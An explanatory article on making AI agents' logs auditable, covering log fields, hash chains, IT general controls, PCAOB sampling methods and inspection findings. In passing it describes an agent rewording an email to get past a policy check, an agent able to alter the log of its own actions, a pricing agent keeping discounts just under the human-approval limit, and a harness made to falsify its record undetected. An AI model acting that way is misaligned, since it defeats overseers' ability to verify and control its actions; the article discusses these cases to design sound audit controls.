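# Record-keeping rules for AI agents: writing them so that an auditor can test them

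## What an agent's log is and what an auditor needs from it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as databases, email or payment services. A log is a list of entries that software writes automatically as events happen. When someone later disputes what an agent did, the log is often the main evidence and sometimes the only evidence. Some laws therefore make logs compulsory. For example, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. A rule like that obliges a company to have a log but doesn't specify how to check whether the log is complete, true and usable.

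Auditors of ordinary company IT systems have worked on that problem for decades, and most of their terms also apply to agents. But the terms only make sense once it is clear which software writes which records.

### One run, step by step

A hypothetical company uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent reads each application, scores it, checks the staff database to see whether the applicant is a current or former employee, and sends rejection emails through the company's mail gateway, the server that handles all its outgoing mail. Company policy requires a recruiter to approve every rejection before the agent sends it.

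As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, which the harness carries out. The harness is the code around the model that passes on its tool calls and usually writes the log of the run. One rejection might go as follows.

1. Request: the harness sends the model the application, its instructions and a list of the available tools. The harness writes the entry.
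2. Model output: the model returns some text, including a score, and a tool call asking for the applicant's name in the staff database. The harness writes the entry, and the model's vendor may keep its own copy of the exchange.
3. Tool call: the harness runs the query. The harness writes the entry, and the database may add a line to its own query log.
4. Result: the harness sends the database's answer back to the model along with the conversation so far. The harness writes the entry.
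5. Retry: the model now requests a rejection email, but the draft mentions the applicant's health and a filter in the harness blocks it. The model produces a second draft. The harness writes entries for the block and the new attempt, if its programmers thought of that.
6. Approval: a recruiter reads the second draft and approves it. The approval software stores the decision, and the harness may copy it into the log.
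7. Effect in the world: the harness hands the email to the gateway, which accepts it. The harness writes down the gateway's answer, and the gateway writes an entry in its own log. Whether the email ever reached the applicant is something the harness has no means of observing.

The loop of output, call and result repeats until the model returns a reply without a tool call. At nearly every step, the harness records its own actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

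The one exception to this division of labour is a few tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. A single request can set off several searches before any reply comes back. If the recruitment agent searched the web for an applicant this way, the company's harness could record only what Anthropic reported.

Retries and approvals are the steps most likely to be missing from an agent's log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent much like this one, whose log shows a customer query and then an email. The log doesn't show that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent modified it and tried again, or that a human gave approval. From the two logged entries alone, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check.

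### A log entry, field by field

Here is an invented entry for the rejection email, the 41st in the log.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 41 | Position in the log; the harness numbers entries as it writes them |
| Time | 2026-11-12 09:41:07 UTC | When the harness wrote the entry, by its own clock |
| Run ID | run-5583 | Shared by all entries about this one application |
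| Account | svc-recruiting | The account the agent uses to log in to the gateway |
| Model | example-model-4.1 | The model that produced the tool call |
| Operation | execute_tool | The kind of event, here the use of a tool |
| Tool | send_email | Which tool |
| Call ID | call-7c19 | Links the model's request to the tool's result |
| Arguments | to: applicant 20817; text: file 88f2 | What the model asked the tool to do |
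| Approval | m.ortiz, 09:40:52 | Who approved the email, and when |
| Result | accepted, message 5A31 | The gateway's answer, with the gateway's own number for the email |
| Error | none | The type of failure, if the call failed |
| Previous hash | 9e04… | A fingerprint of entry 40 |
| Hash | c7d1… | A fingerprint of this entry and the previous hash together |

Most of these fields follow formats published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the operation, tool, call ID, arguments, result and error. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the model and a conversation ID, which serves as the run ID here. The account, approval and hash fields are additions, because OpenTelemetry's list of fields for a tool execution does not include them.

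A harness that follows the convention with its default settings would also leave out arguments and results, two of the fields an auditor most wants. OpenTelemetry makes both optional and warns that they may contain sensitive information. Without them, entry 41 would show that the agent sent an email at 09:41, but not the recipient or the text. Nian and colleagues distinguish between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it.

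They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the company kept the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if the approval field were deleted from the table, an auditor could not use the log to confirm or refute that a recruiter approved every rejection.

It can be reasonable to leave content out of the log, since job applications are full of personal data and full transcripts are expensive to store. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting only a reference in the entry. Entry 41 does this with the email's text. Someone then has to preserve the second store too, because if the company deletes file 88f2 after a month, an auditor can't use the reference to retrieve the text.

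### Occurrence, completeness, accuracy and integrity

Auditors assess a log one property at a time, because each property fails in its own way and needs its own test.

Occurrence means that every recorded event happened. If the harness writes its entry just before it contacts the gateway and the connection then drops, the log shows a rejection email that was never sent. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) uses a broader term, "validity", which requires that recorded events happened, that they relate to the organisation, and that people or systems executed them according to prescribed procedures. An email sent without a recruiter's approval meets the test for occurrence but not for validity.

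Completeness is the reverse, meaning that every event has an entry. A log is incomplete if the gateway accepts an email and the harness crashes before recording it. Entries can also be missing without a crash. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, Dai and colleagues found records that looked orderly but omitted tool calls that SWE-agent had rejected, for this or one other reason.

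An auditor checks occurrence by picking entries from the log and looking for the matching emails at the gateway. To check completeness, the auditor has to start outside the log, from the gateway's list of messages or the pile of applications, and look for the matching entries, because no sample of the log, however large, can contain a missing entry.

An entry for a real event is inaccurate if a detail in it is wrong or was recorded late. Suppose the harness fills in the model field from a settings file, but the vendor has moved the company's requests to a newer version without notice. The entry then lists the wrong model for the decision. If rejections of older applicants jumped that week, an investigator relying on the log would rule out a change of model, even though that may be the cause.

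Integrity means that entries have not changed since the harness wrote them. It is lost if, for example, an applicant complains and an administrator then adds an approver's name to the log entry for an email that nobody approved. GAO also counts destruction as a loss of integrity, so deleting entry 41 would be a failure too.

### What a hash chain or signature can show

Integrity is the property for which cryptography offers the most. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, the harness computes each entry's fingerprint over the entry and the fingerprint before it:

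hash of entry 41 = H(hash of entry 40, text of entry 41)

If someone later edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and a program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. Deleting an entry from the middle has the same effect.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can edit an entry in a bare hash chain and then recompute every hash after it. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain. The usual remedies are to regularly copy the latest hash to a place the administrator cannot reach, or to add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a four-step scale: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed.

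All of this protects only entries that already exist, a limit that was part of the aim from early on. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) proposes a scheme that stops an attacker who captures a machine from secretly altering entries written before the capture, but the guarantee does not extend to later entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) requires an untrusted logger to prove that logged events are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Neither guarantee covers an event that was never logged.

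Suppose the agent sends 120 rejection emails in a day and the harness writes entries for 119 of them. The chain links the 119 entries correctly. The entry numbers show no gap, because the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry. A signature doesn't reveal the omission either, because the harness signs whatever it has written, true or false. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a programming harness called aider a hash chain over its own record and then making it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

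To find the 120th email, an auditor needs a count that the harness did not produce, and in the example the mail gateway has one. The gateway is a second writer, meaning a component that keeps its own record of the same actions and is outside the control of the agent and the team running it. The message number in entry 41 is more useful to an auditor than either hash because it leads to the gateway's record, which the harness could not have written.

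### A duty, a control and evidence

A duty to keep records, a control that makes the records reliable, and evidence that the control worked are three different things, and a company can have any one of them without the others. Discussions of logging often treat them as one.

The duty to keep a log comes from a law, a contract or a policy. In the example, it might read "the company shall log the actions of its recruitment agent." Auditors need criteria, which are statements of what is required, to compare with what they find. GAO asks that criteria be relevant, reliable, objective and understandable. The rule for the recruitment agent meets these standards poorly, because two competent auditors could look at a log with 119 entries for 120 emails and disagree about whether the company had complied.

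A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. One control for the missing email would be to have someone outside the recruitment team compare the gateway's list of messages with the log every day, in both directions, and investigate every difference.

The evidence is whatever shows that this comparison took place and did its job: the dated results for each day, the differences found, and what the company did about them. Neither a written procedure nor the agent's log shows this. GAO divides the assessment of a control into design (could it achieve its aim?), implementation (does it exist and is it in use?) and operating effectiveness (did it work, consistently and at the relevant times, during the period under audit?). A well-designed daily comparison could start on schedule in January and lapse for all of August because the one person who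 ran it was on leave, with no change in the wording of the duty.

### IT general controls

Even when it runs every day, the comparison of emails is only as reliable as the two lists it compares, and it depends on who may edit those lists, change the harness or switch off logging. IT general controls cover access, program changes, development and operations, and the reliability of every application on a system depends on them. GAO describes general controls as policies and procedures that apply to all or a large segment of an organisation's information systems, and warns that weaknesses in them can "circumvent or impair" the more specific controls that depend on them.

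Access is the most obvious case. Privileged access means rights that let a person or program change data, settings or logs outside the normal functions of a system. An administrator who has it can rewrite entry 41. So can anyone using a former administrator's account, which is why auditors check how quickly companies remove leavers' access. The agent's own access needs the same scrutiny. If its account, svc-recruiting, can write to the log folder and the agent has a tool for running commands, it can alter the record of its own actions.

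Changes to software matter just as much. Suppose a developer turns off detailed logging for two hours to track down a fault, and the agent sends 300 emails in that time. The company's control over changes has failed, even though nobody has tampered with an entry and the hash chain is intact. GAO expects someone to authorise, document, test and independently review such changes. For an agent, they should include changes to the model version, the instructions and the list of tools, since any of these can change what the agent does even if the harness's code stays the same.

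GAO also lists segregation of duties, which means splitting work so that no one person controls every critical stage of a process. In the example, the team that runs the agent should not also administer its log. If one engineer can change the harness and edit both the log and the gateway's list of messages, they can make the two lists agree, and the daily comparison will find no differences.

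## How auditors test IT controls: the removal of leavers' access

To keep former administrators and other leavers out of their systems, companies use a control such as "IT removes the access of departing staff within one working day". An auditor testing whether a company followed this rule for a whole year first has to establish several other things, including who left.

The usual method in the US is based on three standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. *AS 2201* covers testing a company's controls over financial reporting, *AS 1105* covers evidence, and *AS 2315* covers sampling. They are meant to protect people who rely on financial statements, so in a few places they fit an agent's log badly, but most of the method still applies.

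Suppose the company with the recruitment agent is listed in the US, and its HR department reports that 240 people left during the year.

### Risk, walkthrough and design

The auditor starts by asking what could go wrong if the control failed. A leaver who can still release payments or edit the agent's log poses a much greater risk than one who can only book meeting rooms. AS 2201 requires more evidence when a control is more likely to have failed and when the consequences would be worse. A history of errors, a change in the people doing the work and dependence on other controls raise the risk. The auditor may leave out controls whose failure could not lead to a material error in the accounts.

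The auditor then does a walkthrough, following a single case from beginning to end using the same documents and systems as the staff. The case might be an engineer whose last day was Friday, March 6. An HR officer entered the date, the HR system opened a ticket, and on Monday a technician closed the engineer's network account. The team that runs the recruitment agent separately closed the engineer's account on the agent's administration console.

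At each point the auditor asks the person doing the work what the procedure requires, and then what happens in different cases, such as when a contractor leaves or someone is dismissed at noon. In this invented example, the auditor finds two gaps this way. Contractors are not in the HR system, so nobody opens a ticket when they leave. The engineer also knew the password for svc-recruiting, the account the agent uses, and nobody changed it.

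Both are faults in the control's design, because staff could follow the procedure exactly and still leave a former colleague with access. Another is that "within one working day" has no defined starting point. If the period starts when the ticket opens, and HR enters a leaving date three weeks late, IT can meet its deadline even though the account stayed open for three weeks.

An auditor gains little by sampling a control that could not work, so this example assumes that the company repairs it. The rule now covers contractors and shared passwords, and the time limit runs from the end of the person's last working day. The auditor still has to test operating effectiveness, meaning whether staff followed the rule all year.

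### Four kinds of test

AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the auditor does here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the IT manager how and when the team closes accounts | The manager may be wrong, or may describe the procedure instead of the practice |
| Observation | Watches a technician close an account | It covers one moment, and people may work differently under observation |
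| Inspection | Reads the tickets and the system's timestamps for a sample of leavers | It is only as good as the documents, which someone may be able to edit |
| Reperformance | Takes the list of leavers and the list of open accounts and independently works out who still has access | It takes more work, and both lists have to be complete |

Under both AS 2201 and AS 1105, an auditor can't conclude that a control works from inquiry alone, partly because people may be dishonest and partly because they may be mistaken. An IT manager can say in good faith that the team closes every account within a day, and be right about every ticket the team received, but not know about leavers for whom HR never opened a ticket. As a narrow exception, an auditor who tested the control properly in September, and sees little risk that it has stopped working since, may cover the months up to the end of the year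 by asking whether anything has changed.

The same reasoning applies to what a model writes about its own conduct. If someone asks the recruitment agent why it rejected an applicant, or whether it waited for approval, the reply counts as an answer to an inquiry. It may help the auditor find the right entries, but it can't replace them, even if the harness has copied the reply into the log.

AS 2201 also says that an auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the financial statements. If no former employee misused a user account this year, the company may have closed the accounts promptly, or nobody may have tried to use them. The absence of incidents is equally weak evidence about the controls around an agent.

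### Checking the list before the leavers

The auditor now needs a population, the full set of cases from which to draw a sample. The auditor starts with HR's list of 240 names. Because the company produced that list, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that make it so. The auditor therefore compares it with lists that other departments keep for other reasons. HR's list should include people who drop off the payroll and contractors whose invoices stop. In the example, the comparison finds nine contractors whom HR left out, which brings the population to 249.

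The nine cases missing from the list are the most likely to have failed, because whatever caused HR to forget them probably also stopped the ticket from opening.

A test of completeness has to start from payroll and invoices. Sampling from IT's closed tickets would have been easier, but it would have tested only occurrence, because each ticket represents an account that someone says they closed. The nine contractors have no tickets, so even a check of every ticket would have missed them.

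The PCAOB's sampling standard makes the same point using sales as an example. An auditor who suspects that a company shipped goods without recording the sale should sample the shipping documents, not the sales ledger. For the recruitment agent, the equivalent of the shipping documents is the mail gateway's list of messages.

How such a list reaches the auditor also matters. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly. If an outside firm runs the mail gateway but the recruitment team downloads the list and passes it on, someone could have removed lines. In this case, a newer paragraph of AS 1105 requires the auditor to understand how the company received and handled the file, and then to test either whether the company modified it or whether its controls over such files work. The amendments that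 added this paragraph apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

### How many leavers to test

An auditor who samples accepts some chance of being wrong and describes it with two numbers. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of deviations (here, late removals) that the auditor would accept without changing the planned conclusion. The risk is the chance that the sample supports that conclusion even though the true rate is that high.

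The sample size follows from these two numbers if the auditor expects to find no deviations. Let p be the true rate of late removals. A leaver picked at random was handled on time with probability 1 − p. The chance that n leavers picked at random were all on time is

(1 − p) × (1 − p) × … × (1 − p) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor wants this chance to be no larger than the chosen risk when p equals the tolerable rate. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

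n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

with the result rounded up to a whole number.

| Risk | Tolerable rate | Items to test, with no deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22 |
| 10% | 9% | 25 |
| 5% | 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a sample of 59 works as well for 5,000 leavers as for 5 million. For a population as small as 249, the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. If 12 of the 249 removals were late, a random sample of 59 would miss all 12 about 3.6% of the time, which is below the 5% the auditor accepted.

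AS 2315 treats a tolerable rate of 5% or less as reasonable when the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it. Its example of 60 items with no deviation at a 5% rate agrees with the formula. Large firms work in the same range. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed the Big Four and two other international firms, and calculated control samples of between 22 and 59 items from the typical settings the firms reported.

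### Where 25 comes from

Auditors often test 25 items of a frequent control. The formula gives exactly 25 for a 10% risk and a 9% tolerable rate, so that sample size is defensible for a control that can fail one time in eleven without much harm, but weak for one that must fail less often. If a control fails 5% of the time, 28% of 25-item samples will still show no failures. The survey also doesn't establish 25 as a general standard for controls, because the only firm that named it as a minimum did so for tests of revenue transactions.

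Other customary sample sizes are less closely connected to the formula. Wolters Kluwer, a vendor of audit software, lists the usual guidance as 2 items for a monthly control, 8 for a weekly one and 30 for a control that operates daily or more often. The 30 is close to the 29 in the table, but the 2 is not close to any figure there. If a monthly control lapsed in August and worked in the other eleven months, a test of two random months would miss the lapse five times out of six. An auditor who tests only two months must therefore be relying mostly on other evidence.

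Auditors customarily check the same number of items whether a control operates once a day or thousands of times. Suppose the recruitment agent sends 100,000 rejection emails in a year and the auditor checks 30 for a recruiter's approval. If all 30 have one, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 9,500 emails went out without approval. To lower that limit to 100 emails, or 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000.

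Reading 3,000 emails by hand is tedious, but a script can match all 100,000 gateway messages to approvals. AS 1105 lists the situations that may call for testing every item, and one is when the auditor can automate a procedure and apply it to the whole population. Testing all 249 leavers is even easier. Testing every item removes the risk that comes from sampling, but not the risk that the population was badly chosen.

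The formula also assumes a random sample. Five of the six firms in the survey permit haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system. According to Christensen and colleagues, only one of them requires a larger sample to compensate in tests of controls. People who pick items this way may avoid a thick file or an unusual name, and those may be the cases that went wrong.

### Two late removals out of 59

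The auditor draws 59 leavers at random from the whole year. The system shows that 57 of them had their access removed within one working day. One account stayed open for 12 days. IT is sure that it closed the last account on time but can't find any record of when. AS 2315 ordinarily treats an item that the auditor can't test as a deviation, so the auditor counts two deviations. This rule is worth copying for agents, because without it a company with missing log entries would do better in an audit than one whose entries showed a fault.

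Two deviations in a sample of 59 is a rate of 3.4%, which is below the tolerable 5%. The auditor still can't accept the control on that basis, because a control that fails 5% of the time would produce two or fewer deviations in a sample of 59 about 43% of the time. AS 2315 likewise states that two or more deviations in a sample of 60 may leave too high a risk that the true rate exceeds 5%.

A control can be effective without being perfect, though, and the causes of the deviations matter as well as their number. Suppose the account left open for 12 days belonged to an administrator of the agent's log, and it stayed open because the only technician who handles that console was on holiday. The auditor should then check the accounts of all administrators who left during that fortnight. A typing error in one date would have much narrower implications.

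Firms differ on what to do after finding a deviation. They can enlarge the sample, test another control that covers the same risk, or conclude that the control failed. Two firms told Christensen and colleagues that the auditor can double the sample and accept the control if no further deviation turns up. With an initial sample of 59, allowing this second test after one deviation raises the probability of accepting a control that fails 5% of the time only from 4.8% to 5.6%. Another firm usually doesn't enlarge the sample, because it expects to find more deviations.

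### Deficiency, significant deficiency, material weakness

Under AS 2201, an auditor who concludes that a control has failed gives the failure one of three grades. A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A significant deficiency deserves the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in its financial statements in time. A single material weakness obliges the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, unless restrictions on the audit prevent any opinion.

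The auditor grades a fault by what it could have allowed to happen. If a former accountant's login could still release large payments for two months, that may be a material weakness even if the login history shows no use. The auditor then looks for a compensating control. If the bank refuses any large payment without a second person's approval, and that check is precise enough to stop a material error, the grade may fall. Several minor faults that affect the same account may also together amount to a material weakness.

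The scale is hard to apply to an agent's log because every grade is defined in terms of the financial statements. Nobody has an equivalent of "material misstatement" for 100,000 rejection emails. Whether 40 missing approvals are a minor fault or a serious one presumably depends on whether they are scattered at random or all concern applicants who mentioned a disability. If a law requires complete logs but sets no threshold, each auditor has to invent one.

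The timing of these audits also suits a logging duty poorly. The auditor's opinion on controls refers to a single date, usually the end of the financial year, and the evidence for it may cover less than the full year. If the company replaced a bad control in October, and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor can ignore the old one in that opinion. That is reasonable for a balance sheet dated December 31, but it doesn't help an applicant who disputes a rejection from March and needs the log to have been reliable then. A logging duty would need a stricter rule, which AS 2201 also contains. An auditor who wants to rely on a control when auditing the financial statements has to show that it worked for the entire period of reliance.

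### Why one test of an automated control can be enough

Suppose the company replaces the technician with a script that runs every night, reads the HR system and closes the accounts of everyone whose last day has passed. The script follows the same instructions for every leaver, whereas the technician might forget someone. If the auditor tests one example of each kind of case, say an employee, a contractor and a person with two accounts, they would learn almost nothing from testing fifty more employees. The firms in the survey accordingly use sampling less for automated controls than for manual ones.

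The auditor needs evidence that the script stayed the same. AS 2201 describes a method for this called benchmarking. In one year the auditor tests the automated control itself, which sets a baseline. In later years the auditor may skip that test if the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them. To skip it, the auditor must also verify that the control hasn't changed since the baseline, for example from a report showing when the programs in use were last compiled.

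Changes to data and settings matter as well as changes to code. A script that nobody has edited for two years will stop working for contractors if someone deletes "contractor" from its table of staff types. The auditor also has to set a new baseline from time to time, because conditions can change even if the program doesn't. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file holds only positive amounts and fails once credits start to appear.

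So the argument for a single test holds only if the control has not changed since the auditor tested it and it handles similar cases the same way.

### The same reasoning applied to an agent

KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) describes an AI tool that reviews users' access to a system and removes some of it without asking a human first. Suppose the company uses a similar agent to remove leavers' access. The agent reads departure notices and uses tools to close accounts.

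It is hard to be sure that this agent hasn't changed since the auditor tested it. The company can edit its prompt or tools, and the vendor can update the model. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, publishes the control framework that AS 2201 gives as an example of a suitable one. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) warns that models, prompts and settings can change rapidly, "sometimes without visible notice". AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software whose code the customer can't modify. That restriction doesn't prevent changes to a model on a vendor's servers, because the vendor can change the model for every customer.

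Good change control solves much of this problem. The company can keep the agent on one model version, if the vendor allows it, record the version of the prompt and tool list with every run, and require approval for each change. COSO recommends treating models and their configurations like any other IT asset, with restricted access and documented approvals. An auditor could then determine when the agent changed and who approved the change, at least for the changes the company knows about.

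But freezing the agent doesn't make it handle similar cases the same way. COSO stresses that the output of generative AI is probabilistic. Given the same departure notice, an agent might close both of a person's accounts in one run and only one of them in the next. If an agent fails in 2% of cases, a single test will succeed 98% of the time, so one success is very weak evidence that the agent is reliable. For audit purposes, such an agent is more like the technician than the script, because auditors need a sample to estimate its error rate.

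Each change of model, prompt or tools also arguably starts a new population. With twelve versions in a year, testing 59 items per version means testing 708 items. An auditor could pool the versions, but pooling can hide a bad one. If one version ran for a month and failed half the time, while the other eleven never failed, the failure rate for the year would be about 4.2%, within a 5% tolerance.

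Agents are, however, far easier to test than technicians. A company can test a copy of the agent on 3,000 invented departures, which it could never do with a person. COSO lists performance tests on prepared cases among the leading approaches. The results apply only to the version tested and to cases like those in the test set. They also don't show whether the live system logged what it did, so an auditor would still need a sample of real cases.

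COSO also suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change from pass or fail to a set of tolerance ranges. This would not be entirely new, since the PCAOB's sampling standard, which uses tolerable rates, has applied to audits since 1983. Some tolerance for an agent's misjudgments may be unavoidable, but extending it to missing log entries would be risky, because the harness is ordinary software that can record every action it carries out.

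Anyone designing controls can use this difference between the model and the harness. If the prompt merely instructs the model to wait for a recruiter's approval, the auditor has to sample. If the harness blocks any rejection email that lacks an approval, whatever the model outputs, the auditor can test the block once for each route by which an email can leave and then rely on change control. One of COSO's examples works partly this way. An agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry only when its confidence in a match exceeds a set threshold, and changing the threshold requires approval from several people. Benchmarking is suitable for the comparison with the threshold, but not for the confidence score if a model produces it.

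### What accounting firms recommend for agents

Accounting firms that have begun to publish advice on auditing AI largely agree that auditors should keep the old categories of IT general controls and extend them. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* keeps all four categories and extends them to the model, the pipelines that feed it data, the orchestration software that runs the workflow, and the agents. BDO also asks whether the company's regular reviews of user access cover agents at all, which bears directly on the removal of leavers' access. The answer can depend on whether the agent is built into the accounting system, works through the same screens as a person, or connects through a programming interface.

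De Boer (2026), an advisory partner at PwC Netherlands, recommends in *When AI agents interact with each other* that companies put prompts under version control and formally approve changes. Each agent should have its own identity instead of a shared service account, and an entry in a central catalogue that lists its purpose, owner and permitted tools. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) also warns that shared accounts weaken the audit trail. In the recruitment example, if two agents and an engineer all log in as svc-recruiting, the gateway's record can show that an email was sent but not which of them sent it.

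De Boer also argues that the old categories are not enough. Logs may show that an agent called a tool but not why, and a series of permitted actions can together breach policy. For example, a pricing agent might keep approving discounts just below the limit that requires human approval. De Boer recommends monitoring such patterns as they develop. This is plausible, but an auditor would still need a definition of "unusual" to test the monitoring against.

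The evidence to keep depends on the human's role. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* (2026) distinguishes agents whose output a person approves before use from agents that a person only monitors. For an approved output, the evidence comes from the reviewer's sign-off or from repeating the work. For a monitored agent, it is the exception log, the history of threshold changes, and proof that someone dealt with alerts in time.

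All of these firms sell related services. BDO ends its article by inviting readers to contact its risk assurance team, and de Boer works in the part of PwC that advises on responsible AI. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because BDO takes its definition of reliance on AI from COSO, and one of the COSO document's authors works at EY. BDO, de Boer and KPMG argue from hypothetical cases and report no data on whether the extended controls catch faults that the old ones miss. The advice on identities and change control is still sound, because it follows from the reasoning behind benchmarking and from the need to know who did what, but the case for monitoring behaviour is more speculative.

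The firms' advice is most useful where it explains what a provider's reports and certifications don't cover. Companies that rely on an outside provider usually ask for a report by the provider's auditor, known as a SOC 1 report when it concerns financial reporting. Under AS 2201, such a report counts as evidence that controls operated effectively only if it includes tests of their operation and the results. KPMG cautions that standard SOC 1 reports may not address every risk of an agent built into a vendor's product, and that AI certifications generally don't address the risks that matter for financial reporting. CPA Practice Advisor's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* adds that the American Institute of CPAs has not yet issued guidance on AI in SOC 1 reports, and that the reports may therefore contain little about model behaviour, retraining or prompts.

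Checking that the list is complete, the hardest step with leavers, is even harder with agents. The auditor could check HR's list against the payroll, but agents don't appear on a payroll, and KPMG notes that a complete inventory is difficult to establish when staff across a company can create them. A catalogue of agents lists only those that somebody registered. It would omit an agent that an employee runs under a personal login, although someone still pays for that agent's model calls. To find unregistered agents, an auditor would have to start elsewhere, perhaps from the model vendors' invoices or the list of access keys that the company has issued.

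## What inspections of IT controls and audit trails keep finding

Auditors don't always follow the method described above, and the organisations they examine often lack the controls. Inspectors in three fields have published the failures they found. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of listed companies and writes their rules, medicines regulators inspect drug factories, and the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022.

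### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

PCAOB inspectors choose some of an audit firm's finished audits, read parts of the files and interview the people who did the work. Their most serious finding is that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts or controls. The serious-deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one such finding.

The fault in these cases is the auditor's, and the company's controls may have been fine. The PCAOB cautions in *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) that a serious deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong or that the company has an undisclosed material weakness. The inspectors often can't tell, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures. From 2023 to 2025 they reviewed 185 PwC audits and found serious deficiencies in 26. In connection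 with those inspections, one company restated its accounts and another revised its report on its controls.

The inspectors also don't choose a representative sample of audits. Of the 64 they reviewed at PwC in 2025, they chose 48 because of risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other 4. Within each audit, they generally concentrate on the complex or risky parts. A serious-deficiency rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that one in five of all audits is bad.

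The random picks are only slightly more informative. For 2024, PCAOB staff expected serious deficiencies in about 19% of the randomly chosen audits and 37% of those chosen for risk. For 2023 the figures were 39% and 40%, so choosing by risk made almost no difference that year. The random picks also appear to come mainly from the large firms that the PCAOB inspects annually, which would make them of little use for judging small firms. Twelve audits are also too few to judge a single firm, because even if all 12 were faultless, the true rate of serious deficiencies could be as high as 22% by the sampling formula used for leavers.

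### Untested reports, unexplained reviews and tests that stop early

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) covers 171 firms and more than 800 audits. It gives examples of faults that staff frequently see in audits of controls, but no count for each. Several of these faults would matter just as much for an agent's log.

One recurring finding concerns reports from the company's own systems. Suppose a manager checks a list of overdue invoices every month and the auditor confirms that the manager did so. If nobody has tested whether the list contains every overdue invoice, the manager's check is weak evidence that overdue invoices are being caught. The PCAOB found that some auditors had skipped this test and relied on reports because the reports came from the company's system.

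The recruitment company could easily make the same mistake with a weekly report of rejection emails that lack a recruiter's approval. If the report draws only on the harness's log, it could be empty because recruiters approved every email, or because the harness failed to record the ones they never saw.

The PCAOB found that even when auditors were searching for signs of fraud, some had not sufficiently tested whether their list of accounting entries was complete. A search of an incomplete list could miss a false entry that someone had deliberately left off.

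Testing of data or reports was still one of the two most common areas of serious deficiency at both BDO and Grant Thornton in the 2025 inspections, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). It seems to be less of a problem at PwC, where inspectors cited the evidence standard, AS 1105, nine times in 2023 and twice in 2025.

Another recurring fault is in how auditors test controls that rely on a person's review. For example, a manager reviews and signs the sales forecast that supports the value of a subsidiary. The PCAOB found auditors who had not evaluated what the manager did to decide that the forecast was reasonable. The signature alone doesn't show whether the manager would have noticed a bad forecast.

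The approval field in entry 41 has this weakness. It shows that m.ortiz approved the email at 09:40:52, but not what was on the screen or how long the recruiter looked at it. If the log shows 300 approvals by m.ortiz in ten minutes, or two seconds each, every email has an approval but the control is probably worthless. The company could test the recruiters more directly by mixing in a few drafts with known faults and counting how many they stop. The harness would block these drafts from being sent even if a recruiter approved them.

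The PCAOB also found auditors who tested a control partway through the year and did nothing to check it for the remaining months. They didn't even ask whether anything had changed, though asking can sometimes be enough. This omission would be more serious with an agent, because the vendor could have replaced the model after the test.

Some faults involve the division of work. In some audits, particularly of smaller companies, auditors failed to look for a control that would stop one person from both preparing and posting accounting entries without approval. In others, they accepted a compensating control that did not address all the risks the failed control was meant to cover.

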